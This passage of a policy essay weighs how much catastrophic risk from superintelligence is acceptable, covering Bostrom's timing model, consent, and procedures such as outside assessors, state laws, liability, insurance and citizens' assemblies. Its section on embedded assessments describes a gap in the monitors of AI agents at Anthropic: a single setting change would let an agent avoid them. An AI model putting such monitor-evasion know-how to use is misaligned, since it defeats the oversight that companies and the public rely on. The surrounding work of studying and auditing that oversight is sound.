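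Bostrom then adds that people who place less value on years of life further in the future should wait longer, unless life after superintelligence would be so much better that they are impatient for it to begin. People who dislike gambling with their lives should also wait longer. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system. Under many assumptions, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before fully deploying it.

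How much a person gains from an early launch of superintelligence depends on their age and health. If superintelligence added 20 years to everyone's life, a person with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80% on purely selfish grounds, while a child with 70 years left should accept no more than 22%. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people generally have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a society that gives priority to the worst off should therefore move faster.

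### What the timing model leaves out

The model overstates the harm of a short delay. Bostrom derives a life expectancy of 40 years from a constant death rate, which requires 2.5% of people, or 200 million, to die every year. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites come to 62 million a year, or under 0.8% of people, because most people are still far from old age. At that lower death rate, and with the risk falling by 10% a year, people should launch when the risk is about 6% instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20%, they should wait roughly ten years, not eight months. The correction doesn't affect the 97% figure, which depends only on life expectancy.

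Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He notes that the probability of doom in his model can also be read as the expected share of the population that dies. In his model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Hardly anyone would agree to the certain killing, and the gamble is arguably worse because it would probably leave nobody to have children or carry on anything people care about.

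He also leaves consent out of the analysis, an omission Häggström calls "shockingly elitist". The surgery comparison supports Häggström. Patients decide whether to have an operation, and a surgeon who operates on someone who has refused commits assault, even if the operation is likely to add years to the patient's life. Half of the Australians in Noetel's survey refused a similar offer at a risk of only 1%. Häggström suggests asking for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

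But refusing the operation affects other patients too. A dying man of 80 might accept a 20% risk, but he can't take that chance if healthier people vote to wait, because no one can launch superintelligence for him alone. Whatever society decides, it will impose a danger on someone who would have chosen differently. One can still argue that the two dangers are morally different, because disease would kill the man if nobody did anything, while developers would cause a catastrophe. That argument is weaker if people block a cure that is ready to use, but nobody knows yet whether superintelligence would provide one.

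Bostrom says that the analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not by itself support any particular policy. For instance, a badly designed pause could move AI development to less cooperative countries or become a permanent ban. In an online discussion of the paper, he wrote that, all things considered, he wouldn't endorse its focus on existing people, but that this focus could form part of a more plausible view. The paper is best read as a good argument for counting the deaths that delay would cause, but a poor guide to how much risk to accept.

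### People without a vote

Even a perfectly democratic decision in the United States would leave out about 96% of the people exposed to a global catastrophe. A country can have the same bad incentives as a company. Suppose a risk of up to 1% would be acceptable if the whole world's gains and losses counted equally. If a country receives half of the gains but has only 4% of the world's population, its ratio of gains to losses is 12.5 times the world's. Voters who considered only their own country would accept a risk of about 11%.

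Governments already endanger foreigners, for example by permitting pollution that crosses borders, but that hardly justifies the practice. Much of that pollution also goes both ways, whereas a country with no advanced AI industry can't impose a similar risk on the United States in return. Under Hansson's rule, its people would need a fair share of the benefits before anyone could justify exposing them to the risk. Counting foreigners' views could also raise the limit on acceptable risk. Someone in a poor country with a short life expectancy may have more to gain from fast medical progress than a comfortable American, so a world vote wouldn't necessarily be stricter than a national one.

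Future people can't vote, and there may be very many of them. Häggström cites an estimate by Bostrom that 10 million billion people could yet live on Earth. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean 10 billion expected deaths, compared with 8,000 if only people alive today count. On the same estimate, a ten-year delay that cut extinction risk by one percentage point would save 100 trillion lives in expectation. At the current rate, about 600 million people would die during the delay, many of whom would have died anyway.

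Extinction may not wrong people who never come to exist, because a right not to be exposed to risk needs someone to hold it. Later generations could complain about a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, since they would live in the damaged world. Extinction would leave no later generations, so the case for counting them has to rest on the value of their lives rather than on their rights. Philosophers are divided on whether to accept that value. Häggström is sympathetic to the argument but considers it unnecessary, since AI threatens people who are alive now.

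### Which disagreements concern facts

Evidence could settle some of these disputes. Researchers may learn how quickly safety work reduces the risk and whether AI can extend lives, and either result could change the best launch date by years. They can also test whether developers forecast AI's behaviour better than outsiders do, and whether people's limits become more stable once they have had time to learn about the subject and discuss it. If they do, that would answer much of Sunstein's case against relying on those limits.

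Other disagreements would remain even with perfect information. Suppose everyone knew that launching superintelligence next year carried a 5% risk of extinction and would otherwise give every living person another thousand years of life. People would still disagree about whether that benefit justifies imposing the risk on someone who has refused it, whether a death from old age during a delay is as bad as a death that a developer causes, and how much the loss of future generations matters. Knowing the exact odds would not give experts or developers any special authority to answer these questions for everyone else.

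## Procedures for setting the limit

Some disagreement about how much AI risk is acceptable will remain even with better evidence, so a society that wants a limit needs a procedure whose result binds even the people who dislike it. AI companies now make most of the decisions themselves and let outside assessors check some of the evidence. Legislators, courts, randomly selected citizens or the whole electorate could take over some of these decisions, but none appears to have set a numerical limit on catastrophic AI risk so far.

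### Company decisions with outside assessors

An AI company writes its own safety policy and estimates the risk from its models. Outside assessors examine the evidence and publish a report. The company's executives then decide whether to go ahead, and they can do so whatever the assessors find.

Until 2026, assessors mostly tested models remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a deeper method in which assessors work at the company with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The first such assessment took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks looking for ways around the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic. The monitors covered only activity labelled as coming from Anthropic's coding tool, so an agent could avoid them entirely if someone changed one setting. METR thought some of the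 weaknesses it found would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of the company's systems.

In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside assessors "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Instead, outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't block METR's reports, but it can make METR remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may tell readers whether it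 thinks a removal was justified.

Anthropic previously had more control. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, published on 20 October, though it removed nothing. Anthropic did remove material from a November report on how much AI is speeding up its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers can see METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning behind them.

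OpenAI's arrangements are more restrictive. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out terms for a six-week visit. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any request for more access. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the most dangerous ones, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

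Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, in which six people will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. But according to terms quoted in Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it breaks the promise of employee-like access.

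NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the staff's internal messages. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

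### Why assessors don't set the limit

Assessors can measure a risk without deciding how much risk is acceptable. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought those models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. This is useful criticism of how Anthropic applied its threshold, but it does not settle whether the threshold was set at the right level.

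In its earlier review, METR criticised Anthropic's evidence but still agreed that the risk was "very low", partly because its own tests supported that conclusion. That phrase doesn't give a probability or establish whether society should accept the risk.

Assessors would also be a poor choice to set the limit. The public did not elect them, and companies choose which assessors to admit, so a company could pick the group with the highest tolerance for risk. Commercial ties can make this worse. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, although Goodfire turned the offer down.

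Assessors' main difficulty is currently a lack of precise claims to check. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' public statements about losing control of AI are too vague to verify. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, wants assessors to publish as much evidence as possible so that outside scientists can help write shared standards. These scientists would suffer in a catastrophe but gain much less than company employees from faster progress, so Cotra expects them to balance safety and speed differently. Involving them would add a different risk tolerance to the process, but the public's tolerance would still not be represented.

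A limit on the total risk from AI would also require assessors to look at several companies together. METR tried this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI answered questions about their models and internal safeguards. However, METR needed each company's approval before disclosing any of that company's non-public information.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. The team has similar access but not the same authority, since bank examiners work for an agency that can order the bank to change. Charnock and colleagues recommend that assessors take serious findings to a company's board, and eventually to a government body if the board fails to act. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that without some such power, the assessments "may not amount to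 much".

### State laws define catastrophes but don't limit them

A legislature could hear from experts and the public, write a maximum probability of catastrophe into law, and give a regulator the power to enforce it. American states have so far defined catastrophe in law but have not set a maximum probability.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

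Only the word "material" in this definition concerns how likely the harm must be, and the law doesn't attach a number to it. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify dangerous abilities, but they choose those thresholds themselves.

New York came closer to setting a limit when its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The act would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable, but they could not have decided it themselves. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law, including its definition of catastrophic risk, close to California's.

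Charnock and colleagues report that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law, which includes publishing a safety framework. A company with a high tolerance for risk could pass the audit, because compliance does not require keeping risk below a maximum level.

If a legislature did add a numerical limit, it would need different limits for disasters of different sizes. California's definition starts at 50 deaths, while LEAP's requires more than 800 million, about 16 million times as many. A limit strict enough for the larger disaster would probably forbid almost all advanced AI if it also applied to the smaller one. LEAP's median expert thinks an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage is more likely than not by 2050.

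Legislatures are also slow, and companies can lobby them. New York took about six months to sign a bill after passing it, and the signed version was weaker. But legislators have to defend their votes in public, and voters can remove them, so their choice of a limit has more authority than an executive's.

### Federal control without a stated limit

The US government has shown that it can stop a release within days. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's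 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

The government evidently considered some risk too high on 12 June and acceptable on 1 July. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had reduced the risk, officials had revised their estimate, or the government had decided to tolerate more. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

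This procedure is fast and enforceable, and officials can use intelligence that no company has. But the limit is secret, so companies can't plan for it and citizens can't object to it. An official could apply a stricter limit to a company that had criticised the president than to one that had not, and nobody outside the government would have the figures to prove it.

The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the president and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary pact on 29 September. Kanchwala, in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, says it covers internal monitoring, outside reviews and oversight by company boards but creates no binding rules. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism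 and police yourselves". The accord may have helped outside assessors get access, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both linked their programmes to it, but it lets the companies decide how much risk to tolerate.

### Liability

Courts can influence a company's tolerance for risk without setting a limit. A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to count other people's losses before it releases a model.

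A company's liability for harm depends on the legal rule. Under negligence, victims have to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand proposed that a defendant is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented, multiplied by the probability of that harm. By this test, a company would be careless to skip a $10 million safeguard that removes a 1 in 1,000 chance of $100 billion in damage, because the expected saving is $100 million. A company that buys every safeguard worth its cost has no further liability, even if the remaining risk is large.

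Under strict liability, the company pays whether or not it was careless. It therefore has to weigh all the remaining risk against the benefits of release, which is much closer to choosing a risk tolerance on society's behalf. This works well for harms that happen often, can be traced to one company and cost less than the company is worth. For example, a court can set damages for a fraud or a faulty diagnosis, and the company can learn from the early cases.

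Neither rule works for a disaster that costs more than the company owns, because the company can't pay more than it has. Economists call such a company "judgment-proof". A large enough catastrophe might also leave no court to enforce either rule.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes an accident that could have been far worse, courts would add punitive damages for the larger disaster the company had risked. The company would then pay for the uninsurable risk before a catastrophe could bankrupt it or destroy the courts.

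Suppose a release has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller accident, and a separate 1 in a million chance that the same flaw kills 800 million people. At $10 million per life, the disaster would cost $8,000 trillion, so its expected cost is $8 billion. To make the company account for that full expected cost, a court would have to add $800 billion to the damages for the smaller accident. Anthropic, at its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, could barely pay. If the chance of disaster were 1 in 100,000, the court would have to add $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil's method can therefore discourage large risks, but in this example it fully corrects the incentive only when the risk is already close to one in a million. It also relies on a smaller accident happening first.

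### Compulsory insurance

A government can require an AI company to insure against harm it could not afford to pay for. The insurer then estimates the risk, and the company pays a premium for it before any harm occurs. If the insurer thinks the risk is too great, it can refuse cover, which prevents the company from releasing its system.

American rocket companies already work under such a rule. The Federal Aviation Administration calculates the largest loss to outsiders that has at least a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, and the company must insure against it, up to a ceiling of $500 million. The company doesn't have to insure against less likely losses. The government's choice of cut-off affects who pays for unlikely disasters, but it doesn't limit the risk of a launch.

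Nuclear insurance covers only part of the cost of the largest accidents. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American nuclear operators buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site, and share the cost of a worse accident through an industry pool. Together these cover about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for any damage above that. Japan's government estimated in 2016 that the Fukushima accident would cost 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or roughly 12 times the American coverage.

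For catastrophic AI risk, the shortfall would be much greater. Suppose a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 800 million people, and the law required $100 billion in cover. At $10 million per life, the expected damage would be $8 trillion, but the insurer would expect to pay only $100 million and might charge a little more than that. A company that expected to earn $50 billion from the release would readily buy the policy. Raising the required cover would help only up to a point, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold well under $1 trillion. At the same value per life, that would cover fewer than 100,000 deaths.

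Compulsory insurance is still worth having for medium-sized disasters, because an insurer with $10 billion at stake would want to see evidence that a company might refuse to show the public. The insurer would also have a financial reason to lower the risk, which assessors and most regulators lack. But insurers would price only the losses they cover, so they can't choose a limit for the largest disasters.

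### How ordinary citizens can deliberate

In a citizens' assembly, organisers invite thousands of people at random and then draw a group from those who accept, balancing it by traits such as age, sex, region and education. The members receive a briefing checked by people on different sides of the issue, question experts, and discuss the subject in small moderated groups. They then vote on recommendations, usually after several weekends. A deliberative poll is similar, but its members answer the same questionnaire before and after the discussion instead of voting on recommendations, so researchers can measure how their views change.

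The method addresses the main weakness of the survey answers about AI, which is that most respondents had hardly thought about the subject. It can't remove every bias. Many people decline the invitation, and those who accept may have more free time, more confidence or stronger opinions. Organisers can also influence the result through their choice of experts and questions.

South Korea used deliberation to decide whether to accept a hazardous technology. In 2017, its government paused construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and promised to follow the decision of a citizens' panel. The organisers surveyed about 20,000 people and chose 500 of them, of whom 471 completed the process. The members studied the arguments for a month and met for three days. In the first survey, 36.6% favoured resuming construction, 27.6% favoured ending it and the rest were undecided. In the final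 vote, 59.5% chose to resume, and the government restarted construction.

Most of the change came from undecided people making up their minds. Among those with an opinion at the start, 57% already wanted to resume construction, so discussion hardly changed the split between the two sides. The panel still gave the government a clear answer within a few months on an issue that had divided the country. However, its members decided whether to finish two reactors, and they did not set a maximum probability for an accident.

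Citizens' assemblies do not always influence policy. In 2017, Ireland's Citizens' Assembly of 99 members and a chair recommended that the country legalise abortion, with 64% in favour of allowing it without restriction as to reason. Parliament then held a referendum in 2018, and 66.4% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", but the government rejected or weakened many of them.

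### Consultations on AI

Public bodies and AI companies have already held several consultations on AI, mostly about how it should behave or how governments should use it:

| Consultation | Participants | Subject | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | Rules for a chatbot | Anthropic trained an experimental model on the rules and later added one principle to Claude's |
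| Meta and Stanford University, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | How chatbots should give advice and treat users | Advice to Meta |
| Belgian citizens' panel, 2024 | 60 people over three weekends | AI's place in society and European policy | Advice to politicians |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people from several countries | How its models should behave | OpenAI changed some of its rules |

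In Anthropic's consultation, people proposed rules and voted on one another's, but they did not discuss them in groups. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. About half of the resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic later added one principle to Claude's rules, on disability rights.

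Meta's forum was a true deliberative poll, with moderated discussions and questionnaires before and after. Participants generally became somewhat more positive about AI. This is weak evidence against the idea that learning about AI makes people more fearful, but the briefing covered chatbots, not systems that might escape human control.

In these four consultations, companies let the public help decide how a chatbot should talk, but they do not appear to have asked participants what level of catastrophic risk is acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues, however, cite proposals for using public input and panels of different interest groups to inform the criteria for accepting risk.

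An assembly on AI risk would need a more careful design than the earlier ones. Members could start with a particular harm, such as the death of a tenth of humanity within ten years, and hear what benefits different experts expect from AI in return for the risk. Organisers could give half the members percentages and the other half odds such as "1 in 10,000", because the format alone can change people's answers greatly. If the two halves still differed widely after several weekends, the members would not yet have a stable limit. Running several separate assemblies would provide another test, because chance alone could move a 50% vote in one assembly of 150 people by about eight points either way.

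### Referendums and the Statement on Superintelligence

A referendum gives every voter an equal say and can bind a government. It also reduces the issue to a yes-or-no question, which people may answer after a few weeks of advertising. A legislature could improve the vote by asking a citizens' assembly to write the question and a neutral summary. Ireland's parliament partly did this when it put its assembly's main conclusion to voters.

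The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. The Future of Life Institute published the statement in October 2025, and more than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The scientific condition also involves a risk tolerance, because no one has specified how much risk "safely" allows. To keep the two conditions separate, scientists could agree on an estimate of the risk, and the public could decide whether it is low enough.

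The statement doesn't specify how to measure public support. One option is a global referendum, but no institution can hold one, and many governments would not allow a free vote. Countries could instead hold their own referendums and combine the results, but they would have to agree on how to count the votes. If ending the ban required the agreement of 60% of the world's adults, it could end with every American opposed, as long as 62.5% of adults elsewhere agreed. If it required a majority in every country, one small country could keep the ban in place.

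Repeated surveys would be cheaper and could reach countries that don't hold referendums. In a random sample of 2,000 people, a little over 62% would need to be in favour to show reliably that public support exceeded 60%. The wording would matter far more than sampling error. The question should state the scientists' estimate of the risk, the expected benefits, who would receive them, and what would happen if the ban continued. Several organisations with different views on AI would have to agree on the wording, since support for "curing disease with AI" and for "risking extinction" could both exceed 60% at the same time.

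"Strong" support also needs to be defined as a number before the vote. In British Columbia in 2005, 57.7% of voters backed a new electoral system proposed by a citizens' assembly, but the government had set the threshold at 60%, so the old system stayed. If officials had chosen the threshold after the vote, supporters would have had a reason to dispute it. A supermajority rule also favours the default. If opinion on superintelligence were evenly divided, a 60% rule for lifting a ban would keep the ban in place, while a 60% rule for imposing a ban would let development go ahead.

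One favourable result might not be enough, because people who supported superintelligence at an estimated risk of one in a million might change their minds if the estimate rose to 1%. Consent would be more meaningful if it applied only up to a stated level of risk and lapsed when new evidence put the risk above that level.

### The procedures compared

The entries below describe how each procedure would work in choosing a limit on catastrophic AI risk, based on how it works now or has worked on other subjects.

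| Procedure | Representation | Competence | Speed | Enforceability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with outside assessors | Almost none | High on the company's own models | Days to months | Weak, as executives can ignore assessors | Wherever the company operates |
| State legislature | Voters in one state | Moderate, with expert advice | Months to years | Strong if the law includes a limit | Companies that do business there |
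| Federal officials | Indirect, through elections | High if they have technical staff | Days | Strong | Exports and foreign users, but not foreign developers |
| Courts and insurers | People who can sue | Good on common harms, poor on new ones | Years for courts, weeks for insurers | Strong up to the money available | Weak |
| Citizens' assembly | High if selection works | Moderate after briefing | Months | None without a promise from government | Usually one country |
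| Referendum | Every voter | Varies widely | Months to years | Strong if binding | Usually one country |

The procedures with the best claim to represent the public are slow, while faster ones are accountable to few people. Slowness is less of a problem in choosing the limit than in applying it, since a society could spend a year deciding how much risk to accept if someone could then check a new model against the limit in a few days. Limited jurisdiction is harder to fix, because every procedure that represents voters covers only one country or state. Foreign developers would have to comply to sell there, but a company that used a dangerous model only inside its own laboratory abroad could ignore the limit.

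### A combined procedure

Different people could supply the value judgment and the estimate. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose such a division for systems such as automatic brakes. An authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which the system will operate. Engineers then test whether the system meets that standard. Levy and Perl call for public deliberation about the number, since choosing it is a judgment about values. For catastrophic AI risk, the process could have five steps:

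1. The legislature defines the harm, the period and the population, and convenes a citizens' assembly.
2. The assembly recommends a limit. The legislature adopts it by vote, or explains publicly why it has chosen another.
3. Independent experts estimate the risk from a model, using evidence from the company and from assessors with full access.
4. A regulator compares the estimate with the model's share of the limit, then permits the release, requires more safeguards or forbids it.
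5. The legislature reviews the limit every few years, and never in response to a particular model.

The last step protects the limit from a company with a finished product and a large lobbying budget. Liability and insurance could cover smaller harms in the meantime. An international agreement could extend the limit to other countries, but governments would need a way to inspect one another's laboratories.

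Estimating the risk is the weakest step. Levy and Perl's method makes many small random changes to a system's inputs and calculates how often the system would fail. They report that it came within 1% of the exact answer on small neural networks used to prevent aircraft collisions. But the method assumes a particular statistical pattern in the results that does not hold for every system, and it leaves out deliberate attacks. Without such an assumption, testers would need about three million independent trials with no failures to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in a million, and they cannot run even one trial of a global catastrophe.

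Experts would therefore have to rely partly on judgment, and the way a regulator combined their answers could matter more than the limit itself. Suppose the limit for one model is 1 in 200,000 a year, and three experts estimate its risk at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The regulator could combine them in several reasonable ways:

| Method | Combined risk per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
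| Median | 1 in 1,000,000 | Well within the limit |
| Geometric mean (average of the logarithms) | 1 in 215,000 | Just within the limit |
| Ordinary average | 1 in 3,000 | 67 times over the limit |

An official who chose the median of the experts' estimates could approve a model that the ordinary average would forbid under the same assembly limit. The legislature should therefore choose the method along with the limit, before anyone knows which models it will affect. It should also decide who has the burden of proof when the experts disagree too much to give a useful answer. If the regulator must prove that a model is dangerous, the company can release it while the argument continues, but a company that must prove its model is safe may have to wait for years, because the evidence needed to show a risk below 1 in 200,000 doesn't yet exist.
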